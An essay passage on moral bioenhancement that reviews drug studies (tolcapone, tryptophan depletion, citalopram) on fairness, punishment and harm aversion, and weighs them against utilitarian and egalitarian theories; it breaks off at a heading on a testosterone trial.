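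This difference affects what a stronger sense of justice would do. Parfit describes a world whose two halves don't know about each other, with people in one half at a welfare level of 100 and people in the other at 200. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself, or who gives strong priority to the badly off, could prefer everyone to be at 140, although total welfare would be smaller. A deontic egalitarian would find no injustice here, because nobody brought the inequality about, so strengthening their desire to be just would not reduce welfare. But it might not lead to more help for poor people abroad, which was one of Persson and Savulescu's main hopes. Parfit notes that egalitarians who object to inequality only within a community may favour less redistribution worldwide than utilitarians do.

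### Why utilitarians often favour equal money

The numbers so far have stood for well-being, so an extra unit is by definition an equal benefit to anyone. An extra dollar usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. Suppose that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, a common simplification. Moving $1,000 from someone with $100,000 to someone with $10,000 then raises the poorer person's well-being by more than nine times as much as it lowers the richer person's. Utilitarians and almost all egalitarians would favour the transfer. If a drug made rich people more willing to pay for such transfers because they seemed fair, it would raise total welfare.

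Utilitarians also use this fact to explain why people dislike unequal distributions of well-being. In *The Equality Objection*, MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell (2023) compare a society in which 1,000 people have a well-being level of 45 with one in which 500 are at 80 and 500 at 20. The unequal society has the larger total, by 50,000 to 45,000, but many people prefer the equal one. MacAskill and colleagues cite Joshua Greene's suggestion that people find it hard to think about amounts of well-being and imagine amounts of stuff instead. They therefore restate the choice in money, so that either everyone gets $13,500 or half the people get $10,000 and the other half $50,000. They think it is then no longer obvious that the utilitarian choice is wrong.

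That comparison depends a lot on how quickly extra money adds less to well-being. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, 45 corresponds to about $19,600 rather than $13,500. The poorer half of the unequal society would then have only about half the income they would have in the equal one, and the case for the larger total looks weaker. Greene may be right that people confuse well-being with money, but this example doesn't show that the confusion explains their whole objection.

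MacAskill and colleagues have a better argument, about risk. Abel and Beth can each have 45 for certain, or they can toss a coin that will put one of them at 80 and the other at 20. The toss gives each an expected 50, so we can suppose that both rationally prefer it. Anyone who always prefers 45 each to 80 and 20 has to forbid a gamble that both of them want. The argument resembles one that appeals to choices behind a veil of ignorance. An egalitarian can reply that whoever loses the toss will still be at 20 and much worse off than the other, but it is awkward to override both people's preferences for their own good.

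However, dividing money equally doesn't always produce the largest total welfare. Parfit points out that some resources do more for people who are already better off, and Nagel's healthy child is an example. Where justice is understood as equality or priority for the worse off, premise 3 of Kudlek's argument, that the just act sometimes produces less welfare, is true mainly in such cases. A stronger concern for the worse off would usually raise welfare if it made people share their income, but would lower it if it made a hospital spend its budget on very sick patients whom it could barely help.

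### An experiment with tolcapone

In *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans* (2015), Sáez, Zhu and colleagues report the closest thing to a direct test of strengthening this part of the sense of justice. They gave 35 healthy volunteers, 18 of them women, a single 200 mg dose of tolcapone on one visit and a placebo on another. Tolcapone slows the breakdown of dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which pill was which, and the volunteers couldn't tell afterwards.

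At least 90 minutes after taking the pill, each volunteer played a version of the dictator game, in which one player divides money with an anonymous stranger who has no say. Here the volunteers divided tokens whose value changed from round to round. A token might be worth $3 to a volunteer who kept it and $1 to the stranger, or the other way round, with three rates in between. After the last session the researchers paid out one round chosen at random. The changing values made it possible to tell apart two motives that look the same in an ordinary dictator game. Someone who simply values the stranger's gain should give more when tokens are worth more to the stranger, even if the stranger ends up richer. Someone who dislikes unequal payoffs, a motive called inequity aversion, should aim for an equal split of the money at every rate.

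The average gap between the volunteer's payoff and the stranger's fell from $87.08 after the placebo to $80.16 after tolcapone, a drop of about 8% that was unlikely to be due to chance. It fell both when the volunteer ended up ahead and when the stranger did. Volunteers gave strangers $48.03 on average after the placebo and $45.66 after the drug, which was not a significant difference in generosity.

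Sáez and colleagues then fitted a formula to the choices, which gives the value of an outcome to the person dividing the tokens:

- when ahead, value = own payoff − α × (own payoff − other's payoff)
- when behind, value = own payoff − β × (other's payoff − own payoff)

Here α measures how much a person minds being ahead, and β how much they mind being behind. An α of 0.39 means that each dollar of being ahead takes 39 cents off the value of the outcome. α rose from 0.39 after the placebo to 0.49 after tolcapone, and β rose from 0.20 to 0.37. A generous person minds being ahead more and being behind less, so if tolcapone had made people more generous, α would have risen and β fallen. Since both rose, Sáez and colleagues concluded that the drug had strengthened inequity aversion and not generosity.

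### What a smaller gap does to the total

Suppose a volunteer has 100 tokens. The total depends on how many tokens the volunteer gives away and what the tokens are worth.

| Tokens given | $1 kept, $3 given: giver / stranger | Total | $3 kept, $1 given: giver / stranger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 / $0 | $100 | $300 / $0 | $300 |
| 25 | $75 / $75 | $150 | $225 / $25 | $250 |
| 75 | $25 / $225 | $250 | $75 / $75 | $150 |
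| 100 | $0 / $300 | $300 | $0 / $100 | $100 |

When a token is worth $1 to its holder and $3 to the stranger, a selfish person keeps all 100, for a total of $100. A drug that led this person to give 25 would raise the total to $150. A very generous person gives all 100, for a total of $300, and a drug that led this person to give only 25 would halve the total to $150. Both people would have become equally fair. As in the weighing model, the same motive raises the total when it replaces selfishness and lowers it when it replaces generosity.

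The formula shows how tolcapone could have both effects. At this rate the equal split is worth 75 to the giver with or without the drug. Keeping everything is worth 61 after the placebo and 51 after tolcapone, and giving everything away is worth −60 after the placebo and −111 after tolcapone. Because the drug makes both alternatives less attractive, people who waver between either of them and the equal split should choose the equal split more often. When a token is worth more to the giver, every token given away shrinks the total by $2. An equal split then leaves only half as much money as keeping everything, so the pair always gets less money when the giver is more egalitarian.

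Sáez and colleagues don't report total payoffs, so it isn't known whether tolcapone raised or lowered them. Judging by two of their averages, it may have lowered them slightly. The volunteers gave away nearly the same number of tokens after the placebo and after the drug (30.5 and 30.0), but after the drug those tokens were worth slightly less to the strangers. This could happen if people gave fewer tokens when each was worth more to the stranger than to themselves, and more tokens when each was worth less, which would reduce the total. Neither difference was significant, though. Adding up the payoffs in the round-by-round data could settle the question.

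The study was also limited to one dose of one drug in 35 people, and nobody knows whether the effect would last if people took the drug every day. The estimated increases in α and β were uncertain enough that the true increases could have been close to zero. The sums were small, and money isn't the same as well-being. The volunteers' own payoff was always at stake, so the experiment mixes a concern for fairness with feelings about one's own position. Someone who minds having less than a stranger may want justice or may just be envious. Minding being behind looks more like what questionnaires on justice sensitivity call victim sensitivity, and minding being ahead looks more like beneficiary sensitivity.

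Sáez and colleagues mention an earlier study suggesting that L-DOPA, a drug that increases the supply of dopamine, had a different effect from tolcapone and made people more selfish in a dictator game. They suggest that L-DOPA strengthens both short bursts of dopamine and its steady background level, while tolcapone raises the background level and may weaken the bursts. They propose testing this with methylphenidate, which is also thought to raise the background level but acts mainly in another part of the brain.

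*Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine* reviews the tolcapone experiment alongside two others. Women who took pramipexole, which imitates dopamine, shared less with people close to them and more with distant ones. Amisulpride, which blocks dopamine, made women share less and men share more, but only with people close to them. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a 2025 review, describes recordings from the brains of patients with Parkinson's disease. The patients released more dopamine when they rejected unfair offers from a person than when they rejected them from a computer. The recordings are further evidence that dopamine is involved in fairness, but they don't show that more dopamine makes people fairer. No one appears to have published a replication of the tolcapone result.

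The hormone oxytocin may work more selectively. *The role of oxytocin in delay of gratification and flexibility* reports a modified dictator game in which people chose between equal and unequal allocations. After the researchers controlled for differences in total payoff, they found that oxytocin made people more averse to having more than the other person, but not to having less. If that is right, oxytocin should make selfish people share without making generous people hold back. In the token game, it would raise the total when a token was worth more to the stranger but still lower it when a token was worth more to the giver.

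*Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions* used weak electric currents to stimulate people's brains and had them divide income in three situations: knowing their own position, acting as a social planner, and choosing behind a veil of ignorance. Stimulation changed their choices only when they knew their own position. The researchers concluded that when people chose equal incomes in the other two situations, they weren't acting on the same social preference. So a treatment that makes people dislike having more than their neighbours might not change the kind of society they think is fair.

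Even without active treatment, people can care about both equality and the total. In *Causal roles of prefrontal and temporo-parietal theta oscillations for inequity aversion*, volunteers who received only sham stimulation preferred larger totals and smaller gaps, and disliked being behind more than being ahead. A drug might change how much people care about equality, as tolcapone seems to, without making them stop caring about the total.

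### Dividing among other people

A better test of Kudlek's worry would have people divide things among others, with nothing at stake for themselves. Hsu, Anen and Quartz did this in 2008, scanning people's brains while they decided how to divide meals among children. They found separate brain activity linked to the total and to inequality. But a scan can only show what accompanies a choice, and the researchers did not try to change anyone's concern for equality.

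Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, described a government choosing between two screening tests for colon cancer. It could afford to give the cheaper test to everyone at low risk, which would prevent 1,000 deaths. The more expensive test was better at finding early cancers, but the government could afford it for only half of these people, which would prevent 1,100 deaths. The cheaper test for everyone was the choice of 56% of prospective jurors, 53% of medical ethicists and 41% of experts in medical decision making. Most people who chose it gave equity as their reason. Others thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible, or that 100 more lives were too few to justify leaving people out.

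In *Attitudes on cost-effectiveness and equity*, Li, Wong and colleagues later put the same choice to 881 people at three medical institutions in the Boston area in the 2010s. The cheaper test for everyone was chosen by 36% of medical students, 44% of doctors in training and 53% of practising physicians. Women were more likely than men to choose it in all three groups. The researchers had expected concern for equity to fade with training and found the opposite, although they compared different people instead of following the same people through their careers. Fewer than half of those invited responded. In an earlier Swiss study with the same scenario, only 26% of physicians chose the test that prevented more deaths.

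These results support Kudlek better than the tolcapone experiment does. The respondents had nothing to gain, they knew that 100 more people would die, and many said they were choosing what was fair. Strengthening their sense of justice would probably make them firmer in that choice, and might win over some who now hesitate. But it is less clear that their idea of fairness is a good one. Giving everyone the same test doesn't make everyone equally well off, because the cheaper test misses cancers that the other would find, and some people die as a result. The respondents wanted equal shares of a public resource, and Parfit explains why that can seem important even to people who don't think inequality is bad in itself. If a government gives some citizens more than others without a good reason, people may rightly suspect favouritism.

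Some respondents in Li and colleagues' survey worried about how anyone could choose half the population fairly. A government lottery for the better test would remove much of that worry. Everyone would have an equal chance of getting the test, and each person's chance of being saved would be a tenth higher than if everyone got the cheaper one. A person who cared about fair chances could then support the test that saves more lives. Only someone who insisted on equal treatment after the draw would still have to oppose the lottery, even though it gives everyone better prospects, as in the case of Abel and Beth.

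People don't always put equal treatment first. In *Understanding the Preferences and Considerations of the Public Towards Risk‐Stratified Screening*, researchers asked members of the public to think aloud while choosing between screening programmes that treated people differently according to their risk of bowel cancer. Participants typically looked first at how many deaths each programme prevented, and seldom accepted more deaths in exchange for anything else. Some felt a moral duty to choose the programme that did the most good. These results may differ from Ubel and colleagues' because the choice was presented differently, or because people mind unequal treatment less when it follows differences in need. If the second explanation is right, a stronger sense of justice would lead to the most additional deaths where a tight budget forces a health service to exclude people who need help as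 much as those it treats.

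## Refusing to harm and wanting to punish

Many people think that justice requires making wrongdoers suffer. The same people usually think it unjust to make an innocent person suffer, even to save others. Experiments on serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers, suggest that the same drug can make people more reluctant to harm and less inclined to punish, so strengthening one of these motives may not strengthen the other.

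### Paying people back

Persson and Savulescu trace the idea of desert to tit-for-tat, which is also a strategy in game theory. A player who follows it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for a repeated game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Tit-for-tat won the tournament, although it can never outscore its opponent in a single match. It did well because it cooperated with cooperative programs, and the others could not exploit it for long. People who feel grateful for favours and angry at injuries behave in roughly the same way without calculating.

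This explains why the feelings are useful in general, but it doesn't settle whether people should act on them when no good will come of it. Retributivists think wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, whatever the effect on later behaviour. Immanuel Kant held that if the people of an island decided to dissolve their society and scatter across the world, they would first have to execute the last murderer in their prison, even though the execution could not protect a society that was about to disappear. Bentham, by contrast, held that "all punishment in itself is evil" and that we should inflict it only to prevent some greater evil.

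The two theories recommend different sentences. Suppose a theft brings the thief $100 and the police catch one thief in ten. A fine will deter a calculating thief only if it is more than $1,000, because he expects to pay it once in ten thefts. If the police caught half of all thieves, a little over $200 would be enough. A utilitarian who cared only about deterrence would therefore punish thefts more heavily when they were harder to detect, while a retributivist would think the same theft deserved the same fine in both cases.

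Most people seem to sentence as retributivists would, even if they don't think of themselves that way. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, asked people to sentence the offenders in short descriptions of crimes. The descriptions varied in factors that matter to a retributivist, such as how serious the offence was, and in factors that matter for deterrence, such as how often offenders escaped detection. The sentences depended heavily on the retributive factors and hardly at all on the deterrence factors, although many participants said they approved of deterrence.

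A punishment that fits the crime may also deter, so Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov looked at a case where punishing would do harm. In *Intuitions About Penalties and Compensation in the Context of Tort Law* (1993), they asked how large a penalty a company should pay when its product had injured someone. In one version, a higher penalty would lead companies to make safer products. In another, it would lead the company to withdraw the product, leaving only more dangerous ones on the market. Most people chose the same penalty in both versions.

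In the experiments reported in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014), both victims and onlookers often spent money to punish someone who had behaved unfairly, even when the offender would never find out about the punishment and so couldn't learn from it.

Kudlek's premises therefore look fairly secure for punishment. Most people's idea of justice includes desert, and giving people what they deserve sometimes produces less welfare. If a drug strengthened this motive, people would probably punish more without asking whether it would help. The loss of welfare might still be small, because more serious crimes usually both deserve more punishment and need more deterrence. A stronger wish to see wrongdoers punished could even do good if it overcame laziness or fear, for example by leading a witness to testify who would otherwise have stayed silent.

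### Turning down an unfair offer

Researchers often measure the wish to punish with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the split. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders usually reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum (Siegel and Crockett, 2013, *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*).

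Responders may reject a low offer for the sake of fairness, because both players then get nothing, or in retaliation, because the proposer loses more than they do. The refusal alone doesn't show which motive they had. Suppose the proposer has $10 and offers $2. In the formula that Sáez and colleagues used for inequity aversion, a responder for whom each dollar of being behind is as bad as losing β dollars values the offer at 2 − 6β, and rejects it if β is more than one third. A responder who doesn't care about equality but enjoys each dollar the proposer loses as much as gaining r dollars values rejection at 8r, and rejects the offer if r is more than a quarter.

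Whichever motive leads the responder to reject an offer, the players lose the $10 they would have shared, however unfair the split. Rejections might do good outside the game by teaching people not to exploit others. But proposers who learn to make fair offers don't increase the total. They only move money from one player to the other, which a utilitarian would count as a gain only if the responder needed the money more.

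### Lowering serotonin

In *Serotonin Modulates Behavioral Reactions to Unfairness* (Crockett, Clark and colleagues, 2008), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues at Cambridge tested whether serotonin affects these rejections. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, a substance in food. On one occasion the researchers gave 20 healthy volunteers a drink that temporarily reduces the amount of tryptophan reaching the brain, and on another they gave them a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which. Each time, the volunteers played the responder in a series of ultimatum games with offers of 45%, 30% or 20% of the sum.

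The researchers varied the sum as well as the offer, so the same amount of money could be a fair offer or an unfair one. An offer of 6 is nearly half of 13 but only a fifth of 30. Lowering serotonin made the volunteers reject more of the unfair offers but not more of the fair ones. According to Cressey, in *Brain chemical serotonin helps us tolerate foul play*, they rejected about 65% of the 20% offers after the placebo and more than 80% after the drink, and each rejection left both players with nothing.

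When the researchers asked the volunteers to name a fair offer for each sum, they gave much the same answers after the drink as after the placebo. Their mood did not change either, and they did equally well on a standard test of holding back a response. They acted more often on the same beliefs about fairness, which resembles what Persson and Savulescu want to bring about, but they may simply have been less able to control their anger. Rawls warned that anger and a sense of justice can look alike over a short stretch of conduct, and the ultimatum games lasted only an hour.

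### Raising serotonin

The next experiment compared citalopram, a common antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer, with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different chemical messenger. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, 24 healthy volunteers took part. They played the ultimatum game and judged dilemmas in which someone could harm one person to save several.

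*Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports that citalopram made the volunteers reject fewer unfair offers. As in the earlier experiment, their opinions of how fair the offers were stayed the same. The drug also made them more likely to say that harming one person to save others was forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid, as in pushing a man off a footbridge rather than diverting a trolley. Almost all of the effect on these judgements came from volunteers with high empathy scores.

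So citalopram strengthened one motive that people call justice and weakened another. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, seems to do the opposite.

| Change | Rejecting unfair offers | Approving harm to one to save several |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering serotonin | More often | Not tested in 2008 |
| Raising serotonin with citalopram | Less often | Less often, in vivid cases |
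| Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | More often | More often |

Citalopram had mixed effects by utilitarian standards. Volunteers who took it destroyed less money in the ultimatum game, but they also disapproved more of sacrifices that would have saved lives on balance. Whether the drug made them "more just" depends on which motive counts as justice, refusing to harm or wanting to punish.

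Siegel and Crockett think both effects occur because serotonin raises the value people place on what happens to others. Someone who cares more about others will hesitate to take a stranger's money, even if the stranger has been unfair, or to push the man off the footbridge. In support, they cite a brain-scanning experiment in which lowering serotonin weakened the response to fair offers in one part of the striatum, an area involved in reward. Lowering serotonin also strengthened the response in another part when people rejected unfair offers, and the people with the largest increases there also had the largest increases in rejections. Siegel and Crockett take this as a sign that low serotonin makes fairness less rewarding and revenge more so. Brain responses are indirect evidence of motives, but these suggest that the extra rejections were motivated more by retaliation than by a wish for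 equality.

Serotonin may instead make people hold back from anything unpleasant. Siegel and Crockett discuss experiments in which bad moods made people more likely to say that harming one to save many was not permissible, but also more likely to say that *not* harming the one was not permissible. The bad mood seems to have made them say no to whatever they were asked. Citalopram could have had a similar effect in the dilemmas, but this can't be the full explanation, because volunteers who took it rejected offers less often in the ultimatum game.

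### How well the results hold up

The two experiments had only 44 volunteers between them, and later results have been mixed. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, tried to raise serotonin by giving people extra tryptophan for six days. Their 47 volunteers played the ultimatum game before and after. The tryptophan had no significant effect, and the small difference was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Extra tryptophan may be a weaker treatment than citalopram, but the result is worrying for anyone hoping for a lasting change, because nearly all the positive results come from single doses. Even the citalopram results are hard to interpret, because a single dose can reduce serotonin in some parts of the brain.

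Other experiments agree better with the first two. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, used a game in which each player chooses a cooperative or an aggressive move, and found that people with lowered serotonin were more inclined to meet expected aggression with aggression. *Effect of acute citalopram on self-referential emotional processing and social cognition* reports that people who took citalopram cooperated more often in a prisoners' dilemma, a game much like the one in Axelrod's tournament. The researchers had registered their prediction before the trial.

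Psilocybin and MDMA, two recreational drugs that act strongly on serotonin, also made people reject fewer unfair offers, according to *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game*. However, MDMA did not significantly reduce rejections when people decided on somebody else's behalf. If the drug had weakened a concern for justice in general, it should have affected both kinds of decision. The difference fits better with people becoming less angry about their own treatment, although failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none.

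The ultimatum game may also be a poor measure of the wish to punish. Bengart and colleagues mention a series of experiments in which people who rejected many unfair offers were not especially retaliatory in other games or in how they described themselves. Perhaps some people reject low offers because they don't want to look weak.

### Paying to spare someone pain

The dilemmas of the 2010 experiment were imaginary, and people may not do what they say they would. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and real electric shocks in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, and adjusted the shock for each volunteer until it was mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between a smaller sum of money with fewer shocks and a larger sum with more. The volunteer always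 got the money, but the shocks went to the volunteer in half of the choices and to an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end the computer picked one choice and carried it out.

The researchers described the choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for the fact that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains, it is:

value of switching = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

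The number κ measures harm aversion. A person with a κ of 0 will accept any number of shocks for a little more money, while a person with a κ close to 1 will give up almost any sum to avoid a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and one for the stranger's, and the researchers converted these into the price that people put on a shock.

| Volunteers took | Price of a shock to oneself | Price of a shock to a stranger |
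|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 35p | 44p |
| Citalopram | 60p | 73p |

Without the drug, people gave up more money to spare a stranger shocks than to spare themselves. Citalopram raised both amounts by about two thirds or more. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose on average 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. The drug did not change how much the shocks hurt. Nor did it just make people slower to act, because in some trials they had to press a key to reduce the shocks. The effect was larger in lighter people, who got a larger dose for their weight.

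A utilitarian might not agree that the drug made people behave better. Suppose a volunteer can earn 50p by giving a stranger one more shock. On these averages, a volunteer on the placebo would take the money and a volunteer on citalopram would not. But people on the placebo would have accepted the shock themselves for 35p. If the stranger minds it about as much, the volunteer gains 50p and the stranger suffers a loss worth 35p, so refusing makes the two of them 15p worse off in total. Refusing can instead raise the total if the volunteer is callous. Suppose he would shock a stranger for as little as 10p. If citalopram raised this to 17p, he would turn down 15p for a shock that the stranger would need 35p to accept. As with equal splits of money, the effect on the total depends on how selfish the person was to begin with.

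These figures depend on treating pence as a measure of well-being, and the stranger would get no money for his pain. Many people would say that he has a right to be left alone, however much the volunteer stands to gain. But it isn't clear that citalopram strengthened anyone's respect for that right, because it made people just as protective of themselves. Nobody does himself an injustice by taking a shock for 50p, so a desire to be just can't explain why the drug made people more protective of themselves. Crockett and colleagues conclude that serotonin affects how people weigh pain against gain in general.

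In a second experiment, 86 volunteers took either L-DOPA or a placebo. Those who took L-DOPA gave the stranger about ten more shocks than the placebo group, and no longer cared significantly more about the stranger's pain than about their own. Crockett and colleagues point out that this fits the tolcapone experiment. Putting a stranger's comfort above one's own is a kind of inequality, so a drug that makes people dislike inequality could make them less kind.

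More recently, *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports that oxytocin made people less willing to approve of deliberately harming someone, whatever the justification, and made them feel more guilt and shame about doing so. Those feelings increased most in people with low empathy, whereas citalopram had mainly affected people with high empathy. Another recent study, *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments*, found that a single dose of the anti-anxiety drug made no significant difference to moral attitudes.

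*Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy* compares patients whose dementia mainly affects behaviour with patients who have Alzheimer's disease. The first group was less averse to harming others. People with lower harm aversion broke more rules, but the researchers found no evidence that they were more aggressive. The study was small, but it gives another reason to think that not minding harm is different from wanting to hurt people.

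Marsh, Crowe and colleagues (2011), in *Serotonin Transporter Genotype (5-HTTLPR) Predicts Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, studied a serotonin gene instead of a drug. In their study, people with one variant of the gene were less willing to accept harm as a side effect of saving others. The variant made no difference to judgements about intended harm, which is nearly the reverse of what citalopram did. The study had only 65 participants, 13 of whom had two copies of the variant, so the result is too weak to rely on.

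### Is serotonin a "moral de-enhancer"?

The philosopher John Harris has long defended other kinds of biomedical enhancement, but he doubts that drugs can make people morally better. Harris and Sarah Chan used the citalopram results to argue that raising serotonin makes people morally worse, and called serotonin a "moral de-enhancer". In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) reply to three of their reasons.

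One reason for the complaint is that people who took citalopram gave fewer utilitarian answers. Kahane and Savulescu point out that the experiment found this only in dilemmas about seriously harming one person to save more. It would be surprising if serotonin made people less utilitarian about everything, such as giving to charity. They add that the complaint depends on a very simple utilitarianism, in which people should judge each act by its results and consciously calculate those results before acting. Other utilitarians would welcome an aversion to hurting people if it does more good over a lifetime than harm in rare emergencies.

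Kahane and Savulescu also argue that the objection proves too much. Everybody has some serotonin, and most people already refuse to push the man off the footbridge. If it is bad to be less utilitarian, the present level of serotonin is probably too high, and we have a reason to lower it. Only someone who thinks evolution happened to set it at the best level could object to changing it in either direction. Harris and Chan would then have an argument for a different kind of moral bioenhancement, not against all of it.

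This is a good reply to Harris and Chan, but it would be a poor way to make people more utilitarian. Kahane and Savulescu mention the tryptophan drink as a simple way to lower serotonin, and expect it to make people more utilitarian in trolley cases. A utilitarian who gave people the drink might find them more willing to sacrifice one person to save five but, given the 2008 experiment, also more willing to give up money to get back at someone.

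Harris and Chan's second reason is that serotonin puts moral judgement at the mercy of "emotional instinct". Kahane and Savulescu again answer that if emotion is a bad influence, we should want to reduce it. The complaint also relies on the view that calm reasoning leads to utilitarian answers and emotion to the rest, which has had less support than its popularity suggests. Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled studies with 14,003 people in which experimenters had interfered with careful thinking or encouraged it, for example by rushing or distracting people. On average, this had no significant effect on their answers to sacrificial dilemmas.

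Their last reason is that more harm aversion could be dangerous. Harris and Chan give the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on a flight while others stayed in their seats. They ask whether he would have done it if he had been averse to harming people. Kahane and Savulescu reply that the citalopram dilemmas were about harming innocent people, whereas nobody on the plane thought it wrong to stop a terrorist, and the other passengers were just afraid. Schuringa may also have been low in empathy, in which case citalopram might not have affected him at all. This reply seems right, but the later experiment with shocks slightly supports Harris and Chan. It suggests that citalopram also makes people more careful about their own pain, which could make them less willing to tackle a terrorist.

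### What people show when they push the man

So far we have assumed, as most of the researchers did, that a person who approves of pushing the man off the footbridge is at least leaning towards utilitarianism. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. Someone who approves of pushing the man has only rejected one rule that stands in the way of doing the most good, and a selfish person might reject that rule too.

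In their first study, 194 Americans judged four dilemmas of the footbridge kind and rated the acceptability of dishonest business conduct, such as an underpaid executive padding his expenses by $3,000 a year. People who approved more of the sacrifices were more tolerant of the dishonesty (a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match). They also scored higher on psychopathy, a combination of callousness and selfishness (0.29). These correlations are modest, and most people who would push the man are not psychopaths.

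A convinced utilitarian might also be relaxed about ordinary rules, so Kahane and colleagues next looked for signs of concern for the greater good. For example, they asked people how much of an unexpected bonus they would give anonymously to a charity for people in poor countries. People who approved of the sacrifices gave answers that were no more generous or impartial than other people's, even when the researchers controlled for antisocial tendencies. They also identified less with humanity as a whole.

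The citalopram result may support Kudlek's argument less directly than it seems to. Volunteers who took the drug became more reluctant to harm an innocent person and gave fewer utilitarian answers. But if approving of the sacrifice usually reflects indifference to harm, the drug may have made them less indifferent without making them care any less about the greater number. They might refuse to push the man and still give more to strangers.

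### Norms, consequences and inaction

People may refuse to kill in a dilemma like the footbridge because they respect the rule against killing, care little about the five workers, or prefer not to act. Their answer is the same in each case, so researchers can't tell from it which reason applies. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and his colleagues developed the CNI model, which separates these reasons by measuring sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I) (Gawronski and Ng, 2024, *Beyond Trolleyology*).

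To do this, researchers need four versions of each dilemma. In one example, the reader is the director of a hospital where a student has caught a contagious virus. A drug would stop the virus from spreading, but it would kill the student, who has a weak immune system. In one version the virus is deadly to children and old people, so giving the drug would do more good than harm. In another the virus only causes stomach cramps, so giving the drug would do more harm than good. A norm against killing forbids giving the drug in both versions.

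In the other two versions, the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine to go home for treatment, but this may spread the virus. A norm of care requires the director to let her go. Doing so does more good than harm if the virus causes cramps, and more harm than good if the virus is deadly.

The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person does whatever has the better consequences. If not, then with probability N they follow the norm. If they do neither, they choose inaction with probability I and action otherwise. When a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, for example, the chance that someone chooses to act is

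C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose that C is 0.2, and N and I are both 0.5. The chance is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4. The table gives the chance of acting in all four versions, and how it changes when a drug alters only C, N or I. The numbers are invented.

| Version | At the start | N rises to 0.75 | I rises to 0.75 | C falls to 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids the act, which does more good than harm | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
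| Norm forbids the act, which does more harm than good | 20% | 10% | 10% | 23% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more good than harm | 80% | 90% | 70% | 77% |
| Norm requires the act, which does more harm than good | 60% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

In the first row, the footbridge type of dilemma, all three drugs look the same because each makes people less likely to act for the greater good. Only the other rows show that one drug makes people respect norms more, another makes them more passive, and the third makes them care less about consequences.

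Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. In the pooled studies of psychopathy, people who scored high on it were much less sensitive to norms (a correlation of −0.45), slightly less sensitive to consequences (−0.15) and slightly less inclined to inaction (−0.16). So, as Kahane and colleagues suspected, psychopaths who approve of pushing the man are not especially keen on saving the five. Careful thinking went with slightly more sensitivity to both consequences and norms, which is a further difficulty for the idea that reasoning makes people utilitarian.

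In other respects Gawronski and Ng disagree with Kahane's group. The group designed a questionnaire that asked separately about accepting harm for a good cause and about caring impartially for everyone, and found that only the first was related to answers in the usual dilemmas. In the pooled CNI studies, people who reported more impartial concern were slightly less inclined to inaction (−0.14), so impartial concern seems to make some difference. But neither accepting harm nor impartial concern was associated with significantly greater sensitivity to consequences. People who say they want to do the most good don't reliably choose the option that does it, at least in these dilemmas, so Kahane's main doubt about them remains.

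One weakness of the CNI model is that it describes patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts behind them. Another is that people reading the scenarios may disagree with the researchers about whether an act does more good than harm. *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment* reports that Gawronski's group checked this with data from eight earlier studies. Five of the six original scenarios worked as intended, but in the sixth, about an abduction, the norm made no difference to people's answers.

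The citalopram experiment of 2010 used dilemmas of the older kind, so it can't show which of the three numbers changed. If Siegel and Crockett are right that serotonin makes people withdraw from unpleasant prospects, the change may have been mainly in the preference for inaction. The shock experiment suggests that this preference isn't the only thing citalopram affects, because the drug reduced harm whether or not people had to act to reduce it.

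### The testosterone trial

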